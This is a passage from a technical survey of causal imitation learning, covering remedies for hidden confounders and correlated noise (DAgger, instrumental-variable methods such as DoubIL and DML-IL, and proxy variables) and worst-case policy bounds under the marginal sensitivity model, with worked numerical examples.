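DAgger's training data could weaken the effect. The usual version, as described in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), keeps the original demonstrations in that data. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adds that a mixture of the demonstrator's and learner's policies can generate the later episodes. Some past actions in both kinds of data reveal the context, so the learner's own attempts need to outnumber them, or the policy may retain some of the delusion.

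DAgger also takes a lot of the demonstrator's time. In Wen and colleagues' simulated walking task, it scored 701 with 100 queries and 2,170 with 1,000, compared with 2,428 for the demonstrator. A human demonstrator has to judge unfamiliar situations that the learner created, perhaps without the cues they would normally act on.

A demonstrator that has information the robot lacks can give harmful labels. *VLX-Go* (2026) trained a robot to follow people, using labels from a program that knew everyone's true position. Some labels were commands to speed up when nothing in the robot's camera history justified it, and training on all the labels sharply increased collisions. The same procedure improved the robot's performance when it kept only labels that met certain conditions, such as the target still being in the robot's recent view. Even then, the robot's success rates on two tracking tasks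 were 29 and 24 percentage points below the demonstrator's.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) traces the difficulty to demonstrators who act very differently in states that look the same to the learner, as the driver does in the tail-light example. Copying also gives the learner no reason to gather information. A demonstrator who already knows which box holds the prize never peeks into one, so peeking never appears in the learner's training labels. *To Distill or Decide?* adds that copying a better-informed demonstrator works best when the environment is predictable. In its experiments, copying became less competitive with ordinary trial-and-error learning with more noise in a robot's motors. Training the demonstrator under extra noise could make it easier to copy.

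### Practising in the environment

If nobody can label the learner's attempts, the learner can still act in the environment and compare its whole trajectories with the demonstrator's, as GAIL does. Swamy and colleagues' long-run guarantee also covers this approach, because training exposes the learner to the results of its own early mistakes.

In practice, the training can be unstable. Vuorio and colleagues gave GAIL a memory and four times as much data per training step as the other methods. It beat plain cloning in a lunar-landing game where the context swapped two of the controls, but did worse than cloning on two running-robot tasks. It also failed in the bandit, where the demonstrator sometimes pulls a wrong arm at random. A policy that always takes the same action can score as well as any other under the reward GAIL infers, so training doesn't push the policy to reproduce that randomness.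 Any simulator used for practice must also include the hidden context.

### Inferring the context from its effects

Vuorio and colleagues' own method separates learning about the context from learning how to act:

1. Let a policy that cannot see the context explore the environment.
2. Train an inference network to summarise each exploratory episode as a few numbers, θ̂, that help a second network to predict the next state.
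3. Run the inference network on the recorded demonstrations, and clone the demonstrator's action from the state and θ̂ together.
4. In use, update θ̂ after every step and act on the latest estimate.

The second step is a form of variational inference, which trains a network to approximate a posterior that is too hard to calculate exactly. The exploring policy can't see the context, so its actions contain no information about it, and the network has to infer the context from how the environment responds. The network therefore approximates the interventional posterior, even when the engineer later applies it to demonstrations.

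In the bandit, the method closely matched the interventional policy. In the three control tasks, it clearly beat plain cloning, equalled DAgger in two and came close in the third, without querying the demonstrator. But the method assumes that the context stays fixed for the whole episode, which would not be true of a long drive through changing conditions. It also can't recover a context that has no effect on the recorded states, or make up for demonstrations that cover too few situations.

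Whether a learner can avoid exploration altogether depends on the demonstrations. Ortega and colleagues explain that replaying them fails because, once the learner picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because its context may be different. Vuorio and colleagues prove that the learner can avoid exploration if there are infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, and each visits every combination of state and action repeatedly. An analyst can then estimate the environment's behaviour and the demonstrator's policy separately for each demonstration, and the learner gives most weight to the demonstrations whose environment responds as its own does. Real demonstrators avoid dangerous states, so safety-critical records will rarely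 come close to covering every combination of state and action.

### Removing or penalising history

The simplest remedy is to withhold the history, or the part of it that the policy tends to copy. Guo and colleagues trained an add-on network on an operator's takeovers to correct a frozen robot policy. The network performed better without the frozen policy's action as an input, because the operator had been responding to the scene rather than to that action. In a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%.

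When the context is hidden, the history is often the only source of information about it. In the bandit, a learner without memory would pull each arm a fifth of the time forever. A learner that remembered its payouts but not its actions would do no better, because it couldn't tell which arm produced each payout.

Wen and colleagues tried a more selective approach, in which a second network is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features and the action the policy is supposed to predict. Training penalises the policy when this network succeeds, which should remove information useful only for copying the previous action. Reward rose from 592 to 1,296 in the walking task and from 293 to 1,086 in a hopping task, but the improvement was not significant when the inputs were images. Swamy and colleagues also object that such methods have no strong guarantee, since they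 never expose the learner to the consequences of its own mistakes.

*MOON* erases the history only when a trained detector predicts that the robot has left its route, then hands control to a policy trained to recover. This raised the success rate by 5.2 and 6.0 percentage points on two navigation benchmarks. Erasing the history equally often but at random moments lowered the success rate below that of the original policy, so the benefit depends on detecting the mistake. Even then, a robot that has just left an icy road may not have time to recover.

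| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the demonstrator (DAgger) | A demonstrator who knows the context and can label the learner's own attempts | The learner must act to gather information, or the labels depend on things it cannot yet know |
| Practising in the environment | A simulator with realistic hidden contexts, or a setting where mistakes are affordable | Training is unstable, or the demonstrator acts partly at random |
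| Inferring the context with a variational model | Exploration by a policy that cannot see the context | The context changes during an episode or leaves no trace in the recorded states |
| Removing or penalising history | Demonstrations, and knowledge of which inputs invite copying | The history is the only source of information about the context |

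## Correcting for hidden noise with instruments and proxies

History can also help when the demonstrator had no extra information but something disturbed the recording. Suppose a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter along a straight line in gusty wind. The gusts push the aircraft off the line and also change the movements that the log records as the pilot's actions. A gust that lasts for two time steps therefore affects both where the quadcopter is and what the pilot appears to do there. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains that a clone trained on such a log can learn to turn further left when it is already on the left, and so stray further from the line than the pilot did.

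### How gusts bias a clone

Let s_t be the quadcopter's distance to the right of the line and a_t its recorded sideways movement. The pilot always tries to remove half the offset. Each gust u_t is an independent, normally distributed push with mean 0 and variance 1, and it acts for two steps:

s_t = s_(t−1) + a_(t−1)

a_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t + u_(t−1)

Over a long flight, s_t² averages 4. The product of s_t and the gusts in a_t averages 1, because u_(t−1) has already pushed the aircraft once and is still pushing it. Cloning fits the slope

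E[s_t a_t] / E[s_t²] = (−0.5 × 4 + 1) / 4 = −0.25

so the clone removes only a quarter of the offset at each step, however many flights it learns from. In the same wind, its squared offset would average 8, twice the pilot's.

### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a recorded variable that shifts the policy's input for reasons unrelated to the hidden noise. It has to meet three conditions:

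- **Independence:** it is unrelated to the noise in the recorded action.
- **Relevance:** it is related to the policy's input.
- **Exclusion:** it affects the action only through that input.

The previous offset s_(t−1) meets all three. It precedes both gusts in a_t, it influences the current offset, and the pilot responds only to the current offset. If we multiply the equation for a_t by s_(t−1) and average, the gusts drop out, which leaves

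E[s_(t−1) a_t] / E[s_(t−1) s_t] = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5

This is the pilot's true rule. For policies that aren't straight lines, the same idea becomes a conditional moment restriction, an equation that requires some average to be zero for every value of the instrument:

E[a_t − π(s_t) | s_(t−1)] = 0

Swamy and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the intended action. With this assumption, which a causal diagram can't express, they don't need the graphical conditions for matching a demonstrator.

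DoubIL, one of the two proposed algorithms, needs a simulator. It clones the demonstrator, simulates one step of the clone from each recorded state, and trains a second policy to predict the recorded next action from the simulated state. In the quadcopter example, the clone would move the quadcopter from offset s to 0.75s, while the recorded next action averages −0.375s. The second policy therefore learns a slope of −0.375 / 0.75 = −0.5. This works because the simulated state doesn't contain the gust that altered the recorded action. If the simulation is random, however, each training update needs at least two independent draws per record. Ordinary regression on single draws would give a slope of about −0.28 here, hardly better than cloning.

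ResiduIL needs only the record. It trains the policy against an adversary f that tries to predict the policy's errors from the previous state:

min_π max_f E[ 2(a_t − π(s_t)) · f(s_(t−1)) − f(s_(t−1))² ]

The moment restriction holds when the adversary has nothing left to predict. In a lunar-landing game and two simulated running tasks, both algorithms recovered the demonstrator's intended actions better than cloning did. With enough data, they nearly matched the demonstrator's performance in the running tasks. In all these tests, the noise lasted exactly as long as the algorithms assumed.

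Comparing the two policies also tests for hidden noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that the clone's action minus the corrected policy's action equals the average noise in each state. For the quadcopter the difference is 0.25s, so when the aircraft is 4 metres to the right of the line, the gusts push it another metre to the right on average. A large difference can also mean that the instrument is invalid, so the test's reliability depends on how well the three conditions hold.

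### Handling noise and a hidden input together

The airline in the earlier example has both a hidden input (seasonal demand) and hidden noise (operating costs). Shao and colleagues designed DML-IL (double machine learning for causal imitation learning) for this case. As before, the recorded action a_t is the intended action π_E(s_t, uᵒ_t), which depends on the hidden input uᵒ_t, plus noise uᵉ_t with mean zero. Let h_t be the history of states and actions up to the current state. The learner can't see uᵒ_t, so its target is the average of the demonstrator's intended actions given the history, π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, uᵒ_t) | h_t]. Cloning from history instead learns

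E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[uᵉ_t | h_t]

The last term is the bias. Recent states and actions contain traces of the noise, so its average given the history isn't zero. Now take the average of both sides given only the older history h_(t−k), which stops k steps ago:

E[a_t | h_(t−k)] = E[π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k)] + E[uᵉ_t | h_(t−k)]

If the noise lasts fewer than k steps, the older history contains no information about it. The last term is then zero, and

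E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

The derivation requires the current noise to average zero whatever the older history contains. Shao and colleagues state only that uᵉ_t and uᵉ_(t−k) are independent, which is not quite enough. A cost that fades within a week but recurs every month could satisfy this assumption at k = 7 days and still break the equation. So could costs that rise in the high season, because the older history gives clues about the season.

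The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the noise horizon k.
2. Train a roll-out model to predict the next k steps from the older history.
3. Use the model to generate new recent histories and the actions that follow them.
4. Train the policy to predict those actions from the generated histories, minimising the squared error.

Generating the recent history removes its link to the noise in the recorded action. The algorithm must generate the history and the action separately, because generating them together would recreate the link. A more careful version splits the demonstrations into groups and never applies a roll-out model to the group it was trained on.

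The moment restriction alone does not determine the policy. Because h_t includes h_(t−k), a policy that ignored the last k steps and predicted the average action from the older history would also satisfy the equation. The policy network in the experiments could learn such a policy, because it reads the last k + 3 states, which include the instrument. It evidently learned a better one, since a robot could hardly run well on information ten steps old, so the success must depend partly on the network and its training.

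### What the performance bound contains

Shao and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic demonstrator, the expected loss in total reward is limited by

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T² (c · ε · ν + 2δ)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Number of steps in the task |
| ε | The learned policy's remaining error in the moment restriction |
| ν | Ill-posedness: the most that an error in the restriction can understate the error in the policy |
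| c | How much a small change in the intended action changes the distribution of noisy actions (1/2 for standard normal noise) |
| δ | How far the hidden input can be from what the history suggests |

Collecting more data can reduce ε, but it can't reduce δ if the history doesn't reveal the hidden input. When δ is zero, the bound is the one Swamy and colleagues proved for noise alone.

The bound is too loose to certify a policy. With 500 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, a δ of only 0.01 adds 5,000 to the bound, ten times the largest possible total reward. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities an engineer should try to reduce.

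The experiments used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Besides the ticket market, Shao and colleagues tested three simulated robots that had to run at a changing target speed. The recorded data omitted this speed, and noise disturbed the robots' states and actions. DML-IL earned the highest reward on all three robots. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but couldn't infer the target speed, and cloning failed with or without history. However, the researchers had rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that it could be inferred from the history, and few real hidden inputs show up so clearly in recorded data.

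The choice of solver also mattered. The researchers tried two established alternatives to their method of solving the moment restriction. One did well in the ticket market, but both failed on the ant-like robot.

### Choosing the noise horizon

If the assumed horizon is too short, the instrument still contains some of the noise. Suppose each gust pushes the quadcopter for three steps instead of two. Cloning now gives a slope of −0.16, and using the previous offset as the instrument gives −0.34, which is closer but still wrong. Using the offset from two steps ago instead gives the correct −0.5.

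Shao and colleagues measured the effect by giving DML-IL horizons shorter than the true horizon of 10 steps. They scaled reward so that 0 is a random policy's reward and 1 is the demonstrator's reward without noise.

| Assumed horizon | Running robot (half-cheetah) | Ticket market |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
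| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The robot still performed acceptably with a horizon of 6 but lost half its reward at 5, while the ticket policy got steadily worse as the horizon shortened. An engineer therefore can't assume that setting the horizon a little too short will reduce performance only slightly.

If the horizon is too long, the instrument stays valid but becomes weaker. In the original quadcopter example, the average product of the current offset and an older one halves with each extra step back, from 3 at one step to 0.19 at five. The estimate is divided by this number, so random errors in the data affect it about 16 times as much at five steps as at one. Shao and colleagues prove that ν never falls as the horizon grows, and they recommend using knowledge of the task to set an upper limit that isn't much longer than necessary. They acknowledge that the data generally can't confirm the choice.

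### Searching for a valid instrument

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to find the horizon from the data. They first show that DoubIL and ResiduIL perform much worse when noise affects three successive actions instead of two. Their method tests past states as candidate instruments, starting with the previous state and working backwards. For each candidate, it fits a policy that satisfies the moment restriction and calculates the residual, which is the recorded action minus the policy's prediction. It then tests whether the residual is statistically independent of the candidate, and accepts the first candidate that passes.

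Fitting the policy makes the residual average zero at every value of the candidate, so the test can only detect other kinds of dependence, such as a change in spread. A linear system with normally distributed noise has no such dependence. The quadcopter with three-step gusts is one of these systems, so the test would accept the previous offset, which gives a wrong slope of −0.34. Zeng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the test is reliable in linear systems if certain noise terms are not normally distributed, and in nonlinear systems under a separate condition on the residual.

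In the simulations, the search eventually found a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in every setting, and about 90% of the time for the two running robots. Because the search stops at the first candidate that passes, it may select a horizon that is too short when there is little data and a weak test fails to detect real dependence. A prudent check would be to compare the selected policy with ones that use somewhat older instruments. If their actions differ by more than sampling error would explain, the selected horizon is suspect.

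### Using proxies for a hidden variable

A proxy is an imperfect measurement of a hidden variable. Adding one to a clone's inputs may help, but the clone then depends on the proxy's errors staying the same. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) instead uses two proxies to calculate how often the demonstrator would choose each action in a given state, averaged over the hidden variable's overall distribution.

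Suppose that at a certain speed, drivers brake exactly when the road is slippery, which the record omits. One proxy is an unreliable slip sensor, and the other is the car's speed a moment earlier. Among records with a low earlier speed, drivers braked 80% of the time and the sensor fired 78% of the time. Among those with a high earlier speed, the figures were 20% and 42%. Both pairs fit

P(brake) = (5/3) · P(sensor fires) − 0.5

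If the sensor fires in 45% of all records, drivers placed at this speed on a random road would brake 25% of the time. The analyst can calculate this without knowing how often the sensor is wrong.

The calculation requires the sensor to be related to the speeds and the braking only through the slippery road. Both proxies must also carry enough information about the road. If the earlier speed were unrelated to the road, the two groups would have the same figures and there would be no line to fit. With more categories, the calculation inverts a matrix instead of fitting a line, and each proxy needs at least as many distinct values as the hidden variable.

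Bo and Ghassami tested the method on real intensive-care measurements with simulated treatment decisions. The method reproduced those decisions better than two kinds of clone when the patients or the measurement errors changed. The resulting policy still can't detect whether this road is slippery. It picks the action that drivers would choose most often across all roads, so it would not brake here.

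Past and present observations can also serve as the two proxies. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses them to correct reward estimates when the record includes rewards. Like any inference from history, this fails if the hidden variable changes independently at every step. In the paper's simulated clinic, the corrected policy earned only about 1.4% more than an uncorrected one. The clinic also doesn't satisfy the paper's own condition, because it has four recorded health states and two hidden risk levels, and four observations can't distinguish all eight combinations.

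### What these methods leave uncorrected

Tagor and colleagues point out that instrument-based methods don't need a known causal diagram because they make stronger assumptions about the noise. The assumption that noise is additive is often the hardest to defend. Wind may add to a drone's movement, but worn brakes reduce hard braking more than gentle braking, and noise can't simply add to a yes-or-no decision about treatment. Shao and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their method doesn't suit much of healthcare. Without additivity or a substitute, an analyst can generally only put upper and lower limits on what the demonstrator intended.

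Noise that lasts for the whole episode is a separate problem. If a steady crosswind blows throughout each flight, it affects all of the history after take-off, so an engineer can't use the record to separate the wind's effects from the pilot's intentions. An engineer who can collect new data could create an instrument by nudging the aircraft by random, recorded amounts. The nudges would be independent of even a constant wind and would shift the offset the pilot responds to.

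DML-IL removes the bias from noise but not the risk of latching. Its target, π_h, is based on histories in which the demonstrator chose the actions, so an airline's policy that happened to set a high price could later treat that price as a sign of high demand and keep prices high.

The published experiments would probably not reveal this failure. In the simulated ticket market, the prices the policy chooses don't affect the states it later observes. In the running tasks, the rescaled positions reveal the target speed regardless of how the learner has behaved. DAgger would prevent latching here too. It would also remove the bias from noise, because the demonstrator's labels record the intended action before noise alters it.

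## Setting worst-case bounds when matching cannot be guaranteed

Sometimes no set of recorded inputs passes the graphical test, and there is no instrument or proxy to correct for the unrecorded confounders. An engineer then cannot calculate a policy's expected reward, but can still calculate a range that must contain it. Statisticians call this partial identification. If even the bottom of the range is acceptable, the policy may be worth using.

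### Bounds on an action's reward

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let R(s, a) be the average reward from always taking action a in state s. The demonstrator took a in a share P(a | s) of the recorded visits to s, with an average reward of r̃(s, a). In the other visits the demonstrator did something else, so the record doesn't show what a would have earned. It could have earned 0 every time or 1 every time, which gives

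P(a | s) · r̃(s, a) ≤ R(s, a) ≤ P(a | s) · r̃(s, a) + 1 − P(a | s)

The econometrician Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies them to imitation. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is 1 − P(a | s), and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

Suppose a demonstrator makes a single decision, choosing action A 70% of the time and action B 30%. The recorded average rewards are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so the demonstrator earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 on average.

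| Policy | Estimate if nothing is hidden | Lowest value that fits the record | Highest value that fits the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Always B | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Clone (A 70%, B 30%) | 0.81 | 0.495 | 0.915 |

A policy that chooses A with probability p is guaranteed 0.63p + 0.18(1 − p), so no policy is guaranteed more than 0.63. An analyst who ignored confounding would expect "always A" to beat the demonstrator by 0.09, but it could do worse than the demonstrator by 0.18. Cloning has a lower guarantee than "always A", so it is not the cautious choice here.

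### The impossibility theorem

In the model that produces the lowest values, each action yields no reward in the cases where the demonstrator rejected it, as if the demonstrator had read a hidden signal perfectly. Ruan and colleagues prove that, when hidden variables may affect both the reward and the next state, a model of this kind exists for any record in which every combination of values has a positive probability. The model fits the record exactly and makes every policy available to the learner worse than the demonstrator, whatever the starting state. The proof assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state, the action and fresh random influences determine what happens next. The demonstrator can respond to those influences, but the learner sees only the state.

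This result is stronger than the earlier one about diagrams that fail the π-backdoor criterion, because a particular record might rule out the counterexamples used there. No such record can rule out the bad model here, even one that includes the rewards.

The proof works backwards from the last decision, which is the one-step case above. For earlier decisions, the probability of each next state is bounded in the same way as the reward, and the worst model assigns all the undetermined probability to the next state with the lowest value. Suppose there are two possible next states, worth 0.8 and 0.2. The demonstrator took a certain action half the time and reached the better state in 90% of those cases. From the record, the action appears to be worth 0.74, but in the worst model it reaches the better state only 45% of the time and is worth 0.47.

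In 1,000 randomly generated models, Ruan and colleagues found that the learners always did worse than the demonstrator and rarely came within 0.5 of its total reward. In one model they describe in detail, even their own method fell 1.9 short of the demonstrator. Kumor and colleagues found only tiny gaps in their random models, so the much larger gaps here probably arise because Ruan and colleagues tested learners in the worst model that fits each record. The theorem shows that such a model is possible but doesn't establish that it is likely.

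### When only the reward or only the next state is confounded

A guarantee becomes possible again if the hidden variable affects only one of the two. Suppose it affects the reward but not the next state. The analyst can then calculate how often a policy π would visit each state, ρ_π(s), and compare it with the demonstrator's frequency, ρ(s). Using the lower limit for the learner's reward, the problem is

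ν* = min_π max_r̃ Σ_s,a r̃(s, a) · P(a | s) · ( ρ(s) − π(a | s) · ρ_π(s) )

where r̃ ranges over a family of candidate rewards. As in causal inverse reinforcement learning, the guarantee holds if ν* is zero or negative.

With a single decision and positive rewards, ν* can never be that low, as the example with A and B shows. Over many decisions, the learner can compensate by reaching good states more often. Ruan and colleagues describe a test with two states in which nearly all the reward comes from one action in one state. Their published probabilities imply that the demonstrator earns about 0.264 per step in the long run. A policy that always takes the rewarding action in the good state, and elsewhere takes the action more likely to lead back to it, is guaranteed to earn at least about 0.284 per step. The worst-case assumption barely lowers the guaranteed reward in the good state, because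 nearly all of the demonstrator's reward there came from that one action.

CAIL-R, an algorithm for a confounded reward, modifies GAIL by multiplying the learner's training signal from the classifier by P(a | s), so the learner gets less credit for actions that the demonstrator rarely took in that state. It did better than cloning and ordinary GAIL in the two-state test and, over 100 trajectories, in a driving task where only the demonstrator knew about conditions such as a slippery road.

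The guarantee is harder to obtain than these results suggest. If the candidate rewards include one that is positive and equal everywhere, a policy gains nothing under that reward by reaching better states, and ν* is always above zero. GAIL-style training allows almost any reward, so engineers using CAIL-R should not assume that the resulting policy has a guarantee.

CAIL-T handles the opposite case, in which the hidden variable affects the next state but not the reward. At each round it finds the worst transition probabilities consistent with the recorded data, generates the learner's trajectories from them, and then updates the classifier and policy as GAIL does. On intensive-care records, it did better than cloning and GAIL. But its worst case quickly gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose the demonstrator took the learner's chosen action 70% of the time in each state. Under the worst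 model, the learner can then land in the worst state with probability 0.3 at every step, so its chance of avoiding that state for ten steps is about 3%.

### Limiting the hidden variable's influence

These bounds allow for a demonstrator whose hidden information determined every choice. A hidden variable often has a weaker influence, and the marginal sensitivity model puts a limit on it. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) traces the model to work by Tan in 2006, which Kallus and Zhou later extended from evaluating policies to learning them. Let odds(p) = p/(1 − p), and let u be the hidden variable. The model assumes that

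1/Γ ≤ odds(π_E(a | s, u)) / odds(P(a | s)) ≤ Γ

Γ is the sensitivity parameter, which many papers write as Λ. When Γ = 1, the hidden variable has no influence on the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator brakes in 70% of visits to a state and Γ = 2, the probability of braking there is between 54% and 82% for every value of the hidden variable.

Suppose that the rewards in the earlier example are 1 for success and 0 for failure. A failed in 10% of the cases where the demonstrator chose it. The assumption then means that A would fail at most Γ times as often in the cases where the demonstrator rejected it. With Γ = 4, it would fail in at most 40% of those cases, so "always A" earns at least 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. The interval widens as Γ increases:

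| Γ | Value of "always A" | Value of "always B" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.29 to 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.66 to 0.93 | 0.22 to 0.85 |
| No limit | 0.63 to 0.93 | 0.18 to 0.88 |

"Always A" is therefore guaranteed to match the demonstrator as long as Γ is no more than 4. Statisticians call this kind of break-even value the design sensitivity. The calculation requires recorded rewards or a known formula for computing them from recorded variables, and imitation data often include neither.

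### Choosing Γ

An analyst cannot determine Γ from the record but can use the recorded variables as a benchmark. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) recommends leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of the demonstrator's actions change. Suppose that drivers at a certain speed brake 60% of the time overall and 80% of the time when the gap ahead is short. Leaving out the gap changes the odds of braking in the short-gap case from 4 to 1.5, a factor of about 2.7. If this is the largest change that leaving out the gap produces, an analyst who believes that no hidden variable matters more than the gap could set Γ to 2.7.

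That belief needs its own evidence. In the survey by Munroe and colleagues, the odds that a clinician would give fluid were 5.6 times as high for a patient who looked dehydrated as for one who looked overloaded. Hospital records may contain neither finding. Some methods define Γ as this kind of odds ratio, which compares two values of the hidden variable. The marginal model compares each value with the average, so its Γ would be about 2.4 if the two kinds of patient were equally common. An engineer who takes a value of Γ from another paper needs to check which definition that paper uses.

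Sometimes a partly randomised dataset offers a better benchmark for choosing Γ. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a job-training programme that randomised eligibility. They use this randomisation as an instrument to calculate a separate lower bound on the programme's benefit, then choose the smallest Γ at which the sensitivity model's lower bound is no higher than the instrument-based one.

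Without a credible benchmark, an analyst can follow *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) and raise Γ gradually to see how quickly the guarantee weakens. The analyst then has to judge whether a hidden variable could plausibly be as strong as the break-even value. In the tail-light example it could, because the light completely determines the driver's action once the positions and speeds are known, so no finite Γ is large enough. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023), which measures Γ as a ratio of action probabilities, includes a simulated hospital where Γ reaches 100.

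An analyst could instead limit how far the hidden variable shifts the odds of each next state, as *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) does for a variable that lasts the whole episode. Bruns-Smith and Zhou consider such limits hard to justify and argue that practitioners can more credibly judge how a hidden variable affected past choices. Their argument is persuasive when analysts can interview the demonstrators, but an engineer may know more about a machine's physics than about its operators' habits.

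### One confounded decision or many

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy to estimate how much reward another would earn. Hidden confounding can make these estimates badly wrong when it affects every decision. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the actions have no effect on the outcome. A hidden coin toss U determines the outcome and also influences the demonstrator, who tends to choose action 1 when U = 1 and action 0 when U = 0. With Γ = 2, the demonstrator's action matches U about 59% of the time. Over ten decisions, an episode of only action 1 is 32 times as likely when the outcome is good as when it is bad. Standard evaluation would therefore estimate that always choosing action 1 succeeds 97% of the time and always choosing action 0 succeeds 3% of the time,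 when both succeed half the time.

The bounds are much more useful if the hidden variable affects only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues consider hospital patients whose unrecorded illnesses influence the first decision about antibiotics, after which staff follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. To find the guaranteed value, they fit a regression that penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. In a simulation, giving antibiotics at the start remained the better policy until Γ reached 5.6. A cruder bound, which divides positive rewards by Γ, could not show which policy was better once Γ exceeded 1.75. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), bounds that allow confounding at every decision stop being informative when Γ is about 1.5.

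The outlook is better if the hidden variable affects every decision but depends on the past only through the current state. For example, a shop manager might adjust prices in response to surprises in demand that are unrelated from one day to the next. For policy evaluation in a simple linear system, Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that allowing for such a variable lowers the guaranteed value by an amount that grows at most linearly with task length if the system is stable, but possibly exponentially if it is unstable. This loss grows only with the logarithm of Γ, so a long task can lower the guaranteed value more than a strong confounder does.

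A patient's socioeconomic status is different because it persists and medical records rarely contain good proxies for it. Under certain conditions, such a variable can be detected because a patient's earlier history helps predict the next state or action even when the current state is known. Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend testing for this dependence and adding recent history to the state if it helps. If the dependence remains, they advise against using their method and recommend measuring more variables or modelling the hidden state explicitly.

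### Learning a robust policy

A robust policy maximises the guaranteed value, or the guaranteed improvement over an existing policy, instead of the estimated one. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's algorithm does this for a sequence of decisions:

1. Estimate P(a | s), the demonstrator's action probabilities.
2. Starting with the last decision and working backwards, add each recorded reward to the best guaranteed value available from the next state.
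3. For each state and action, calculate the average of these totals and the average of the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) of them.
4. Set the action's guaranteed value to α times the overall average plus 1 − α times the average of the lowest totals, where α = P(a | s) + (1 − P(a | s))/Γ.
5. Choose the action with the highest guaranteed value.

For action A with Γ = 2, α is 0.85. The overall average is 0.9 and the average of the worst third is 0.7, so the guaranteed value is 0.87, as in the table above. A larger Γ makes the calculation depend on rarer outcomes, which are harder to estimate. In a simulation with 25 variables, the mean squared error of the guaranteed value at Γ = 15 was 433. A correction that makes the result less sensitive to errors in locating the lowest totals reduced the error to 2.7.

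*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies bounds with no limit on Γ to video games. Its algorithm, Causal-DQN, adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the long-run value of each action from images. For each recorded step, Causal-DQN updates the value of the demonstrator's action as usual. It updates every other action as if that action had earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst next state the algorithm finds by sampling.

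Causal-DQN was tested on twelve Atari games, with parts of the screen hidden from it that the demonstrator could see. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 and an ordinary DQN trained on the same records averaged 0.10. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. In Pong, where the opponent was hidden, it learned to follow the ball and aim for the corners.

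The result is striking for such pessimistic bounds, but it depends partly on what the researchers hid. A player can win at Pong without watching the opponent, but no policy can make up for the missing tail light. The main comparison also doesn't include a clone of the demonstrator. Causal-DQN assigns pessimistic values to actions the demonstrator didn't take, so it favours the demonstrator's usual actions. A clone would show how much of its success comes from that alone.

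*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the upper bounds instead. A learner that practises in the environment gets extra reward for moving towards states with high upper bounds. The extra rewards cancel out, leaving the best policy unchanged, so a loose bound should only slow learning. Across 18 tasks with hidden measurements, the method averaged 1.29 times the reward of the same learner without the extra rewards, with a median of 1.09. A learner with memory had a higher average, 1.93, but a median of only 0.89, because it did extremely well on a few tasks and poorly on many others. When all of a hopping robot's joint positions were hidden, the bounds gave no benefit (305 against 304).

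### Whether worst-case policies are too cautious

An obvious objection to a worst-case policy is that it gives up reward to protect against a model that may be very unlikely. The impossibility theorem also means that if we deployed only policies guaranteed to match the demonstrator, we would reject every policy whenever both rewards and transitions may be confounded. In the example with A and B, we would reject "always A" even if it actually earned 0.93.

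Some of this caution comes from loose bounds. In Namkoong and colleagues' simulation, the crude bound stopped separating the policies at a much lower Γ than the tighter one did, with the same data and assumptions. Jin and colleagues attribute the overly conservative policies that Kallus and Zhou's method produces to a loose bound on improvement. A robust policy can also intervene more than one that ignores confounding. In Jin and colleagues' analysis of Head Start, a US preschool programme, a method that ignored confounding enrolled no children, while the robust policy gave priority to those with lower family incomes and less educated mothers.

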